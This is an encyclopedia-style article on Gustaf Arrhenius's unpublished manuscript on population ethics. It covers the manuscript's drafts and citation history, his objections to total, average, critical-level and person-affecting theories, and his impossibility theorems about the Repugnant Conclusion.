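# Gustaf Arrhenius's book manuscript Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations

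## The book, its subject and the history of its drafts

*Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations* is an unpublished book by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, a professor at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. It is about how to compare possible futures with different numbers of people. Arrhenius argues that every existing way of ranking such futures has unacceptable implications, and he proves that no ranking can meet a short list of modest requirements. The book grew out of the doctoral dissertation he submitted at Uppsala University in 2000. Lists of his work have included it as forthcoming from Oxford University Press since at least 2013, but no published edition had been found by December 2026.

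Arrhenius has instead shared a manuscript, on condition that readers not pass it on. Public knowledge of its contents therefore comes from his dissertation, papers in which he published much of the same material, and readers who cite the drafts by page.

### Populations, welfare and the Repugnant Conclusion

Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, a four-page summary of the book, points out that policies with long-run effects change how many people will exist and who they will be. We therefore can't evaluate such policies by asking how to divide things among a fixed group of people, as discussions of fair distribution usually do. We need a population axiology, which is a ranking of possible populations by how good they are, where the number, identity and welfare of the people may all differ.

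*On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (Carlson 2015) sets out the framework of the 2012 draft. A population is a finite set of lives in one possible world, and each life consists of a particular person living a particular kind of life. The relation "at least as good as" ranks populations. It must be reflexive (every population is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). It need not be complete, so two populations may be incomparable, with neither at least as good as the other.

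In this literature, welfare is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, distinguishes it from the beauty or drama of a life and from its moral merit, since an upstanding citizen can be miserable. He also distinguishes it from what he calls contributive value. The contributive value of Scott's life, for example, is the difference in value between a population that includes him and the same population without him. Classical utilitarians hold that this equals Scott's welfare. Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average welfare, hold that Scott's life adds value only if he is better off than the average of the others. Much of population axiology is a dispute about how contributive value depends on welfare. Arrhenius warns against settling this dispute by definition, since a theory of what makes a life good for someone is not yet a theory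 of what makes a population good.

Arrhenius takes no side on what welfare consists in. His general results hold whether it is pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, a list of objective goods such as friendship and knowledge, or some mixture of these. He assesses whole lives, partly because the value of completing a life's project is hard to assign to any one moment, and partly because lives differ in length. He doesn't think his results depend on that choice, and he says that, with some care, one could put the same questions in terms of welfare over a shorter period. Two lives are at the same welfare level if they are equally good for the people living them. A level is positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is worse than a neutral life.

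The best-known difficulty in the field concerns total utilitarianism, the view that a population is better if it has more total welfare. Suppose one population has a billion people with excellent lives at welfare 100, and another has 101 billion people with lives barely worth living at welfare 1. The totals are 100 billion and 101 billion, so the second population is better according to total utilitarianism. The same is true for any starting population, however large and happy, because enough lives barely worth living will always add up to a greater total. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, states it as the claim that for any population of blissful lives there is a better one made up entirely of drab lives.

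Arrhenius says in the précis, and again in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, that this is a problem for more than just utilitarians. The comparison holds other things equal, so liberty, justice, culture and other values don't decide which population is better. Anyone who thinks welfare matters at least when nothing else is at stake still has to decide, and that includes nearly everyone with a moral view.

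### Three futures

The dissertation opens with a paradox about three possible futures. Arrhenius gives no numbers, but invented ones make the steps easier to check.

| Future | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at welfare 12 | 120 billion | 12 |
| B | 1 billion people at welfare 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| C | 1 billion people at 100, 9 billion at 1 | 109 billion | 10.9 |

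In the A-future, we use up the earth's resources while the population grows, leaving a crowded world of poor lives. In the B-future, a smaller population enjoys very high welfare. Arrhenius expects most people to find it evident that B is better than A.

Suppose we aim for B and secure excellent lives for as many people as planned, but fail to slow population growth. The result is the C-future, which contains a billion people exactly as well off as those in B, plus nine billion others whose lives are poor but still worth living. The extra people harm nobody and have lives worth having, so it seems wrong to say that their existence makes things worse. C is therefore not worse than B.

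The next comparison is between C and A, which are the same size. In a move from C to A, the fortunate billion would lose 88 units each, 88 billion in all, and the other nine billion would gain 11 units each, 99 billion in all. A has the higher total and the higher average, and everyone in it is equally well off. Calling A worse than C would mean siding with a privileged minority against both equality and the general good, so A is not worse than C.

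The last two judgements, that A is not worse than C and that C is not worse than B, together imply that A is not worse than B. This contradicts the first judgement, that A is worse than B.

This chain assumes that "not worse than" is transitive, which is true only if every pair of futures is comparable. If C is incomparable with B, then C is not worse than B. A can then be not worse than C and still be worse than B. The informal paradox is open to this objection, which is one reason to want the exact theorems, whose framework allows for incomparable populations.

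Arrhenius presents the puzzle as a simplified version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. He notes that the two differ, since Parfit held that C is worse than B, and perhaps also that A is worse than C. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already given an informal proof in 1989, and Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson a formal one in 1991, on assumptions that Arrhenius considers stronger than Parfit's. Arrhenius calls his own opening version "hopelessly vague" and reports that critics had challenged all three judgements, at least two of them on pretty good grounds.

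Arrhenius thinks the paradox matters because of how moral philosophers test theories. They look for a fit between general principles and considered intuitions about cases. The usual worry is that this test is too weak and will rule out only the wildest theories, but the paradox raises the worry that no theory can pass it. If all three judgements survive scrutiny, our considered beliefs contradict one another, and no consistent theory can respect them all. Since a moral view must be consistent to be justified, none would be justified. To find out whether we are in that position, we have to replace the loose judgements with exact and much weaker conditions and see whether the contradiction remains. Arrhenius calls these adequacy conditions, and he spends most of the dissertation collecting them.

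### From two theses to a forthcoming book

Arrhenius grew bored with his medical studies and signed up for courses at the philosophy department in Uppsala, where Wlodek Rabinowicz was his first teacher. He spent 1994 to 1997 in Toronto, and the university there is where he defended an earlier version of part of his Uppsala dissertation. The Toronto thesis, *Population Axiology* (2000), ends with a proof that no population axiology meets all his conditions. The Uppsala dissertation, whose acknowledgements are dated 17 April 2000, follows its chapter of axiological theorems with a chapter on what we ought to do, which contains two more theorems. The logician Kaj Børge Hansen checked all the proofs. Parfit sent long written comments on one of the papers behind the dissertation, as did Blackorby, Donaldson and Walter Bossert. Arrhenius says he owed his greatest intellectual debt to two friends,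 Krister Bykvist and Erik Carlson. Carlson later wrote one of the main critiques of the theorems.

The earliest date given for the book itself is 2009, in Pablo Stafforini's bibliography, which lists Arrhenius (2009), *Population ethics*. Carlson worked from a draft dated September 2012. Thomas lists a 2013 manuscript, as does the Swedish philosopher Kalle Grill, whose 2015 article on the value of human survival, *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv*, calls it a very extensive investigation. These dates don't establish how many versions there were, because a bare year in a bibliography, unlike the date Carlson gives from the draft, may record only when someone received a copy.

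Publication seemed close at that point. In October 2013, Academia Europaea's profile *Gustaf Arrhenius* (2013) listed "Population Ethics" with Oxford University Press as "forthcoming, 2014". Carlson still listed it as forthcoming in January 2015, as did Thomas in 2016 and Thornley (2021) in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*. The monograph is easy to confuse with Arrhenius, Bykvist and colleagues (2022), *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, a collection of chapters by many authors that Oxford did publish.

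Arrhenius is still working on the question his dissertation began with. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Gustaf Arrhenius* page lists a September 2025 talk at McGill University titled "Impossibility Theorems and Moral Justification".

Arrhenius's 2017 précis is the closest thing to an authorised public account of the book. He wrote it for *On Population Ethics*, a special issue of the *Ars Vivendi Journal*, and refers in it to "my book" and to the theorems "presented in the book" as though the text were settled. The précis contains no proofs and no chapter list. Arrhenius compares a future of ten billion people per generation whose lives are barely worth living with one of a billion people whose lives are very good. He shows how classical utilitarianism can favour the larger population, then reports that every proposed way of avoiding this result has implications at least as absurd. He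 is tentative about what to conclude. He presents moral nihilism, the view that moral questions have no correct answers, as one possible response among many, and says research on how to interpret the theorems is still in its infancy.

The framing had changed a good deal since 2000. In the dissertation, Arrhenius complained that moral philosophers like to claim their problems have practical importance but rarely support the claim, and he did not argue that the paradox was a practical problem. The précis begins with nuclear waste, which needs to be isolated for at least 100,000 years, and most of its first page is about climate change. Arrhenius writes that how far we should cut emissions depends on the weight we give to future people's wellbeing.

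That is true, but it doesn't follow that climate policy has to wait for the right population axiology, and Arrhenius has since helped to argue that it doesn't. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) summarise a 2019 paper they wrote with him, in which they argue that politics limits how fast the world can decarbonise and that all the plausible axiologies probably imply going about as fast as politics allows. If that's right, the case for the book rests mainly on what the theorems mean for moral justification, as it did in the dissertation.

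### The plan of the manuscript

No table of contents is public, but it can be partly reconstructed from readers' references to the manuscript. Page numbers below are from the September 2012 draft unless marked otherwise.

| Place in the manuscript | Matter | Reader | Nearest part of the dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp. 41 and 45 (2013 draft) | Definition of a population; the question of time set aside | Grill | Chapter 2, basic concepts |
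| p. 130 | Theories on which some goods outweigh any amount of others | Carlson | Chapter 6, discontinuity and lexical levels |
| pp. 146–150 | Defence of a condition called Inequality Aversion | Carlson | Chapter 6, section on Non-Elitism |
| Chapter 9 | Person-affecting theories | Greaves | Chapter 8, first half |
| Chapter 10 | Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism | Greaves | Chapter 8, second half |
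| Chapter 11, roughly pp. 289–346 | Six axiological impossibility theorems | Carlson | Chapter 10, four theorems |
| Chapter 12, including pp. 366–376 | Normative theory, with two theorems | Greaves, Carlson | Chapter 11 |
| p. 378 | Doubt that any satisfactory axiology exists | Carlson | Chapter 12, summary |
| pp. 388–391 and 400 | Informal list of conditions; more on superior goods | Carlson | Perhaps the appendices |

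The large gap is chapters 3 to 8. The corresponding part of the dissertation covers, in order, total and average utilitarianism, theories on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, critical-level theories (on which a life must pass some threshold of welfare to add value), lexical theories, egalitarianism and the priority view. The page references at 130 and 146–150 suggest that the manuscript roughly keeps this order. Its discussion of existing theories is evidently much longer, since the axiological theorems begin on page 151 of the dissertation and near page 289 of the 2012 draft.

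The chapter numbers suggest that Arrhenius moved or cut the dissertation's chapter on desert, the idea that the value of a person's welfare depends on what that person deserves. In the dissertation, this chapter comes between the one on person-affecting theories and the theorems. In the manuscript, the theorems directly follow chapter 10, so the desert chapter is no longer there. The manuscript also has eight chapters before person-affecting theories, while the dissertation has seven. Arrhenius may have moved desert forward, or he may have cut it and split another chapter in two. A cut would have lost little, because he had published a separate article on desert in 2003.

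The dissertation and the manuscript number their impossibility theorems differently. The fifth and sixth theorems in the dissertation are normative, meaning that they concern which choices are wrong, while the fifth and sixth in the manuscript are axiological, and its two normative theorems form a separate pair. When later writers discuss "Arrhenius's sixth theorem", they mean the manuscript's sixth, which he regards as his strongest result and which is not in the dissertation.

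### How people have read and cited it

The clearest record of the manuscript in use comes from a graduate class on population ethics that the philosopher Hilary Greaves taught at Oxford in the summer of 2015. *Week 3*, her reading list and handouts for the class, lists chapter 10 as core reading alongside work by Jan Narveson and John Broome. Greaves told students that Arrhenius had let her share the text "on the condition that it not be circulated further", and that she therefore couldn't post it on the university's course website. She emailed it to those who had come the week before, and anyone else had to write to her for it.

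Greaves organised part of her class handout around the chapter's subject, views that count only people who exist now, only people who actually exist, or only people who will exist whatever we choose. Two weeks later she listed sections 9.3 and 9.4 as further reading on whether existence can be better for someone than never existing. She also sent students to chapter 12 for doubts about a tempting way to avoid the difficulties, which is to stop ranking populations and state principles about right action directly.

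Thomas describes the manuscript as "well known in draft form" and as intended to be the major survey of its field. He adds that all the parts relevant to his own discussion had already appeared in print, apart from minor revisions. According to Thornley, the manuscript collects six theorems. The first four are also in the dissertation, the fifth is in a 2003 paper, and the sixth is in papers from 2009 and 2011, so a reader who wants only the theorems doesn't need the manuscript.

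Scholars' citations reflect this. Thomas numbers the theorems as the manuscript does but cites the published discussions. Thornley gives page numbers for the papers and none for the book. Carlson usually cites a paper and the draft together, with page numbers for both. He cites the draft alone on a few points where it adds something of its own. One is Arrhenius's admission that Inequality Aversion is open to intuitive doubt, together with his attempt to derive it from a more compelling condition. Grill likewise relies on the draft for its framework. He cites the page where Arrhenius sets aside the question of when people live as evidence that population axiologists neglect how long humanity lasts. Grill thinks a theory of the badness of extinction needs to consider this.

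No reliable count of citations to the manuscript exists, and one would be hard to make because bibliographies list it as a work of 2009, as a manuscript of 2013 and as forthcoming, sometimes under its full title and sometimes as *Population Ethics*. Some references are also ambiguous. Budolfson and Spears credit "Arrhenius (forthcoming)" with proving that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means giving up some other plausible principle. That description fits the monograph, but the citation could also refer to Arrhenius's chapter on population paradoxes without transitivity, which is in the same handbook as their essay.

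People who cite Arrhenius's published papers may never have seen a draft of the book. In population economics, for instance, *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) cites his 2000 article in *Economics and Philosophy*. That citation shows the influence of his impossibility results, but it should not be counted as a citation of the manuscript.

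## The case against existing theories, from the dissertation to the drafts

Arrhenius tests every theory in much the same way. He states it exactly, usually as a formula, looks for a pair of populations that it ranks wrongly, and then identifies the general requirement it violates. He turns that requirement into an adequacy condition weak enough for people with quite different views to accept. The Repugnant Conclusion, for instance, leads him to require only that there be at least one population of equally excellent lives that no population of lives barely worth living outranks. A theory could satisfy this condition even if it got most such comparisons wrong.

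He also leaves out requirements that too many people dispute. The main example is the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes a population worse. Many find this obvious, but Parfit had expressed doubts about it and several others were ready to give it up. Most of his test cases are imaginary. He allows cases we could never bring about, provided we can clearly grasp what they involve, but he excludes infinite populations because intuitions about infinity so often go wrong.

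### Total and average utilitarianism

The appeal of total utilitarianism is that good lives are good things and more of a good thing is better. The main objection is the Repugnant Conclusion, which some utilitarians accept. Torbjörn Tännsjö, Richard Hare and Jesper Ryberg have each suggested that even comfortable modern lives may be only a little better than neutral. If so, people in a huge population with lives barely worth living would live about as well as we do, which doesn't sound so terrible.

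Even if they're right about how well off we are, we can still compare two futures. In one, the population grows enormously and everyone stays just above neutral. In the other, the population stays the same size and everyone comes to have an excellent life. Arrhenius thinks the second is obviously better. People find the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept because of how it ranks such futures, and facts about how well off we are now don't change that ranking. Tännsjö could say that excellent lives are impossible, which would make the Repugnant Conclusion true but trivial. But his hedonism would still imply that enough lives consisting of one minute of slight happiness are better than any population living as well as people in rich countries do.

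Average utilitarianism, which has been popular with welfare economists, ranks populations of the same size just as total utilitarianism does, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But it implies that a population of one person is better than any number of very happy people if that one person is slightly happier than they are. Greaves gives Jan Narveson's diagnosis of the mistake in her class handout. Making a fixed group happier on average is an improvement, but it doesn't follow that raising the average by changing who is in the group is an improvement too.

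A worse problem appears when we add people whose welfare is below the average. Take ten people at welfare 10. Adding one person at -10 gives a total of 90 across eleven people, an average of about 8.2. Adding ten people at 1 instead gives a total of 110 across twenty, an average of 5.5. Average utilitarianism therefore implies that it is better to add the one person whose life is worse than nothing than the ten whose lives are worth living. This is an instance of what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

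Average utilitarianism also gives strange results when everyone is suffering. If a hundred people have welfare of -10, adding another hundred at -8 raises the average to -9, so the theory implies that creating a hundred more people with lives worse than nothing is an improvement. Parfit had already rejected the theory because of a case like this.

Erik Carlson defended some instances of the Sadistic Conclusion by comparing the populations that result. One is enormous, and the vast majority of its members have lives barely worth living. In the other, almost everyone has an excellent life and one person is just below neutral. Carlson argued that it doesn't seem unreasonable to prefer the second. Arrhenius suspected that this argument relies on our thinking of lives barely worth living as bad for the people who live them, which by definition they aren't. But he conceded that Carlson had given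 some reason to distrust an intuition as general as the one against the Sadistic Conclusion, and he wrote a weaker condition. It requires only that, for some number of lives at some negative welfare level, adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many. Average utilitarianism fails this too, because adding enough people with low positive welfare can lower the average more than adding any given group of people with bad lives would.

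### Ng's and Sider's compromises

Extra people seem to matter more when there are only ten people than when there are already 100 billion. Yew-Kwang Ng built this thought into his theory X′, which multiplies average welfare by a number that grows ever more slowly as the population grows. For n people the multiplier is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, the multiplier approaches 10 but stays below it. X′ therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population at welfare 1 has a value below 10 however large it is, while a single person at welfare 100 has a value of 100.

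In large populations the multiplier hardly changes, so X′ behaves like average utilitarianism and has the same faults. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gives a case that needs only a few people. The population starts with one person at 100, and k is still 0.9. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, and adding one person at -1 gives about 94, so X′ implies that it's better to add the unhappy person.

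Ng knew that, on his theory, adding happy people sometimes makes things worse. He replied that if k is close to 1, this won't happen in the more compelling cases, where the extra people are nearly as well off as everyone else and the population isn't yet very large. But with k at 0.99, adding a billion people to a population of a billion makes things worse even if the newcomers have 75 percent of the others' welfare.

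Theodore Sider's principle GV reduces the weight of individual people instead. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives them weights of 1, k, k² and so on. It does the same for people with negative welfare, starting with the worst off. An extra good life always adds value and an extra bad life always subtracts value, so GV avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion.

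But the best-off person's welfare counts most. If k is 0.5, two people at 10 have a value of 10 + 5 = 15. If one is at 16 and the other at 1, the value is 16 + 0.5 = 16.5, so the unequal pair is better according to GV, even though its total welfare is 17 rather than 20. Additional suffering also counts for almost nothing once there is enough of it. If twenty people are already at -100, any number of further people at -100 will together subtract less than 0.0002. Adding a million of them, along with one person at welfare 1, would be an improvement according to GV. Sider agreed that the theory was unacceptable and had proposed it only to show that a theory of this general kind can avoid treating extra happy people as a loss.

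### Critical levels

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a simpler change to total utilitarianism. Under critical-level utilitarianism, each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed positive amount, the critical level. Adding lives barely worth living therefore makes an outcome worse.

The critical-level theory also fits a common opinion about long lives, which Arrhenius (2008) examines in *Life extension, replacement, and comparativism*. Many people think it better to extend a happy life than to create a new happy one, even if the gain in total welfare is the same. With a critical level of 5, raising an existing person's lifetime welfare from 50 to 60 adds 10, while creating a new person at 10 adds only 5. Arrhenius grants that the theory captures some of our intuitions about longevity, but he rejects it because it contradicts others and has bad implications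 elsewhere.

The Sadistic Conclusion is one of these. With the same critical level of 5, adding 100 people at welfare 1 counts as 100 × (1 - 5) = -400, while adding one person at -50 counts as -55. The theory therefore implies that it is much better to add the one person with a terrible life than the hundred people with lives worth living. However many people suffer, and however badly, it would be worse to add enough people whose lives are worth living but below the critical level.

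Greaves argues in her survey article *Population Axiology*, which shares its title with Arrhenius's Toronto thesis, that a better choice of critical level can't help. If the level is low, an enormous population with lives just above it will be better than any population of excellent lives, which is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion again. If the level is high enough to make that result acceptable, creating quite good lives counts as a loss, and the theory's version of the Sadistic Conclusion gets worse. She cites section 5.1 of the manuscript on this last point.

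Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed a range of critical levels instead. When two populations differ in size, one is better only if it comes out ahead at every level in the range, and otherwise the two may be incomparable. This avoids both conclusions as stated, but Arrhenius objects that it does so by making the wrong populations incomparable. If the range runs from 0 to 5, ten people at -100 count as -1,000 at level 0 and -1,050 at level 5, while a thousand people at 1 count as 1,000 at level 0 and -4,000 at level 5. So on this view we can't say that the thousand people with lives worth living are better than the ten in torment. Incomparability might be plausible if welfare had to be weighed against another value such as liberty, but here only welfare is at stake.

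*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* adds an objection about blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad. If the critical range starts at zero, adding enough blank lives to even a blissful population would make it incomparable with an empty world.

### Griffin's discontinuity

All the theories so far depend on adding welfare up, and James Griffin thought this was their mistake. He thought fifty years of life with close relationships, understanding and great beauty might be better than any number of years with just enough simple pleasure to make them worth living. He suggested that if this is true within one life, it may also be true of populations, and then no number of drab lives would be as good as a certain number of excellent ones.

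Roger Crisp understood Griffin's view as a priority rule, on which enough excellent lives outrank any number of drab ones. Arrhenius points out that such a rule must also cover the lives in between. If enough middling lives can outweigh any number of excellent lives, and enough drab lives can outweigh any number of middling ones, the Repugnant Conclusion follows by transitivity. He thinks Griffin meant the more interesting claim that there is no single scale on which the total or average welfare of such different lives makes sense. On that reading, versions of the Mere Addition Paradox that compare totals or averages fail, and Arrhenius considers this a perfectly legitimate way out of them.

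He then constructs a case that doesn't rely on totals. He starts with a population of excellent lives and adds a much larger group of people with lives barely worth living. He compares this mixed population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone has very low welfare but is slightly better off than the worst off in the mixed population. Griffin holds that the excellent lives alone are better than the equal population, and he seems to accept that adding the larger group doesn't make things worse. It follows that the equal population can't be at least as good as the mixed one, no matter how many people would be better off in it, so in this comparison the welfare of the best off takes priority over everyone else's.

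A defender of Griffin could say that the gains to the worst-off might be tiny, and that perhaps sparing each of them one pinprick can't justify a great loss to anyone else, however many people we spare. Arrhenius replies with the case of a child who will die before the age of ten and a medicine that would give her two more years. Her lifetime welfare would still be very low, but the gain wouldn't be tiny. He also argues that we can break the large trade into small steps, in each of which one well-off person loses very little and many badly off people benefit. Anyone who accepts every step has to accept the whole trade or give up transitivity.

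### Priority and desert

Arrhenius is more sympathetic to the priority view, on which a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. He thinks it explains why an equal distribution often seems better without assuming that equality of welfare is valuable for its own sake. But it doesn't settle how to compare populations of different sizes. Adding up the weighted welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and averaging it leads to most of the problems of average utilitarianism.

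Summing weighted welfare makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach than summing unweighted welfare. Suppose we weight welfare by taking its square root. A billion people at 100 then count for 10 billion, so slightly more than 10 billion people at 1 outweigh them. Without the weighting, it would take more than 100 billion. Giving the worst off absolute priority doesn't help either. It implies that a world in which everyone is in terrible pain is better than one with billions of blissful people and one person in slightly worse pain.

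Fred Feldman tried to solve the problem by adjusting for desert. He assumed that everyone deserves a modest amount of happiness, which he put at 100 units, just for being a person. Someone who gets all 100 contributes 200 to the value of a world, while someone who gets only 1 contributes -49. A world of drab lives is then bad because its inhabitants get so much less than they deserve. Arrhenius finds the idea of a basic level of deserved happiness compelling and thinks many people share it.

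Arrhenius objects that Feldman hasn't kept other things equal. If desert matters because it's good for people to get what they deserve, we should compare populations that do equally well in that respect. Suppose a billion people deserve a welfare of 100 and get it. Their total welfare is 100 billion, and the fit between what they deserve and what they get adds another 100 billion. If 100 billion people deserve a welfare of 1 and get it, their total welfare is also 100 billion, and by Feldman's figures the fit is again worth 100 billion, so the two populations tie at 200 billion. Adding a billion more people at welfare 1 who deserve nothing in particular then makes the larger population better.

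Feldman considered a similar case and said it wasn't clearly repugnant, since the people in the drab population deserve less than we do and get exactly what they deserve. Arrhenius thinks this makes things worse, because if the people with excellent lives are also more deserving, we have even more reason to prefer their world.

Feldman also suggested at one point that 10 units of pain have a value of +2.5 if the person deserves them. If so, we could improve the world by creating large numbers of wrongdoers and punishing them. People who believe in retribution think it's better to punish a crime than to leave it unpunished, but they don't think it's good to have both the crime and the punishment.

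### Counting only some people's welfare

Many people have felt that all these theories start from a mistaken assumption. Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If that's right, there is no moral reason to create someone just because she would have a good life. The views in chapter 10 of the manuscript try to capture this idea by counting only present people (presentism), only people who exist at some time in the actual world (actualism) or only people who will exist whatever we choose (necessitarianism).

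Greaves gives a motive for each of the three views. A presentist may think of morality as a club whose members are her contemporaries. An actualist may say that merely possible people have no interests to protect. A necessitarian thinks morality is about how we treat the people who will exist whatever we do. According to *Population Axiology*, presentism has few if any serious defenders, and actualism is perhaps the most popular of the three. David Heyd has advocated necessitarianism, and Peter Singer has discussed it with sympathy.

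The dissertation tests these views on an energy policy that would slightly benefit people alive now but whose waste would make future people's lives miserable. If we rejected the policy, different people would exist in the future and have very good lives. Presentists have to favour the policy because they count only people alive now, who gain from it. Necessitarians have to favour it too, because they count only people who will exist whichever option we choose, and that excludes both groups of future people.

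Actualism has a stranger problem, because it can imply that whichever option we choose, we should have chosen the other. Suppose we can leave one person at welfare 10, or raise her to 11 by creating someone else at -100. If we leave her at 10, she is the only actual person, and she would have been better off at 11, so we acted wrongly. If we create the second person, she is actual too and her suffering counts, so we acted wrongly again. Actualists can answer that a standard of right action needn't be a method for making decisions, but that doesn't remove the dilemma.

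Greaves's case against necessitarianism has three options:

| Option | The x-people | The y-people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 9 |
| C | any level | don't exist |

The y-people don't exist in C, so when C is available their existence depends on our choice, and a necessitarian ignores their welfare. She therefore ranks A above B, although the y-people lose 8 units each in A and the x-people gain only 1. If we remove C, the y-people exist in every remaining option and their welfare counts. So the ranking of A and B depends on whether C is available.

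Some defenders count everyone's negative welfare and ignore only the positive welfare of people outside their chosen group. These views take everyone's misery into account, but they can still be indifferent between creating people with excellent lives and creating the same number with lives barely worth living. Others give extra weight to the favoured group's welfare but still count everyone else's. That is more reasonable, but it brings the old problems back. For example, if the welfare of living people counts double, as Partha Dasgupta suggested, a little over 200 billion future people at welfare 1 would still outweigh a billion living people at 100.

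Arrhenius also rejects the simple principle that adding a happy person makes a population neither better nor worse. If adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding someone at level 100 both leave the population's value unchanged, the two additions must be equally good, which is absurd. This argument is strong if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", but weaker than he suggests if the principle allows incomparability. Each addition could then be incomparable with adding no one, even though adding the person at 100 is better than adding the person at 5.

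### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

Many of these views draw on the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius calls a version of this the Person Affecting Restriction. The restriction alone doesn't favour present, actual or necessary people, since a future person, like a present one, can be better off in one outcome than in another. Its implications for creating people depend on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing.

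Many philosophers think that living can't be better for a person than never having lived. John Broome argued that if living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

In *Better to be than not to be?*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012) think that if Scott exists and has a good life, we can truly say that existing is better for him than never existing. This comparison is a relation between two possible states of affairs and a person who exists. They don't think it follows that never existing would have been worse for Scott, because then there would have been no Scott to stand in that relation.

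They support this by analysing value in terms of fitting attitudes, so that one thing is better than another if it would be fitting to prefer it. Greaves's handout illustrates a similar idea with a guardian angel who cares only about one possible person. The angel would surely want that person to exist if her life would be wonderful, but not if it would be terrible.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, return to the question and again answer yes. A defender of a person-affecting view can then say that the energy policy is bad for the people who live miserable lives because of it, but must also accept that lives barely worth living benefit the people who live them. In the Repugnant Conclusion, each person in the larger population gets a small benefit from existing, and these benefits add up to more than those in the smaller population. A total utilitarian can therefore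 restate her theory in terms of benefits to people without changing any of its rankings.

If we say instead that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than not existing, the restriction has substantive but terrible implications. It would favour the energy policy, and it can also rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose the x-people and y-people exist in the first of three outcomes, the y-people and z-people in the second, and the z-people and x-people in the third. Only one group exists in both outcomes of each pair, so we can set the welfare levels to make the second outcome better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third.

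### Which of these arguments are in print

The dissertation contains the main objections to every theory discussed here. The 2000 article repeats those against Ng, Sider and critical-level utilitarianism. *The person-affecting restriction, comparativism, and the moral status of potential people* (Arrhenius 2003) covers the person-affecting restriction.

The origins of the chapter on presentism, actualism and necessitarianism are harder to trace. Greaves's handout, in a part that cites chapter 10 of the manuscript, includes a motive for presentism that appeals to a club of contemporaries. The dissertation's discussion of presentism doesn't include this motive. The handout also gives numbers for the necessitarian case, but doesn't make clear whether Greaves or Arrhenius chose them. Arrhenius had already used the same three options, without numbers, in the dissertation to argue against a theory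 by the Swedish philosopher Jan Österberg.

Greaves's survey cites chapter 7 of the manuscript for non-utilitarian theories, and chapter 7 of the dissertation covers equality and priority. If these chapters correspond, the missing discussion of desert may be in chapter 8 of the manuscript.

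## The impossibility theorems, in the order they were proved

Arrhenius proved six impossibility theorems about which populations are better, and two more about which choices are wrong. Each theorem shows that a set of conditions is contradictory, so we have to reject at least one of them. If one was doubtful from the start, we lose little by rejecting it. So he repeatedly replaced disputed conditions with weaker ones and proved the contradiction again.

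### The framework

Arrhenius treats populations as finite sets of lives and assumes that the ranking of them is transitive, though it may be incomplete. He also assumes that, for any number of people and any welfare level, there is a possible population of that many people at that level. Each condition includes the clause "other things being equal", as the Repugnant Conclusion does.

Arrhenius also assumes that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two, so the levels are ordered like whole numbers, and that neighbouring levels differ only slightly. He doubts that welfare comes in ever finer degrees. If it does, we can still pick out a series of levels as close together as we like and prove the theorems for populations with lives at those levels. A ranking of all populations must include these populations, so it cannot satisfy the theorems' conditions either. Critics later asked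 whether slight steps always lead from a terrible life to an excellent one.

The proofs use only the order of the levels. The numbers in the examples below make the steps easier to check, but the proofs never add or average them. The proofs do assume that we can sometimes say one person is better off than another. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, compares the population theorems with Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a few reasonable conditions. The standard remedy for Arrow's problem is to allow comparisons of welfare between people, but the population theorems hold even if we can make all such comparisons with complete precision.

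Thomas's note *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (April 2016) gives short proofs of all six theorems in a common notation. They all use Egalitarian Dominance, under which one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other. In each theorem, Egalitarian Dominance and the other conditions listed lead to some form of the Repugnant Conclusion.

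| Theorem | Conditions besides Egalitarian Dominance | Unwelcome conclusion | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quantity | Repugnant Conclusion | Dissertation, 2000 |
| 2 | Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion | Repugnant Conclusion | Dissertation, 2000 |
| 3 | Inequality Aversion, Non-Sadism, Non-Extreme Priority | Repugnant Addition | Dissertation, 2000 |
| 4 | Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority, Weak Non-Sadism | Repugnant Addition | Dissertation, 2000 |
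| 5 | Dominance Addition, General Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Very Repugnant Conclusion | Article, 2003 |
| 6 | The same as for theorem 4 | Very Repugnant Addition | Articles, 2009 and 2011 |

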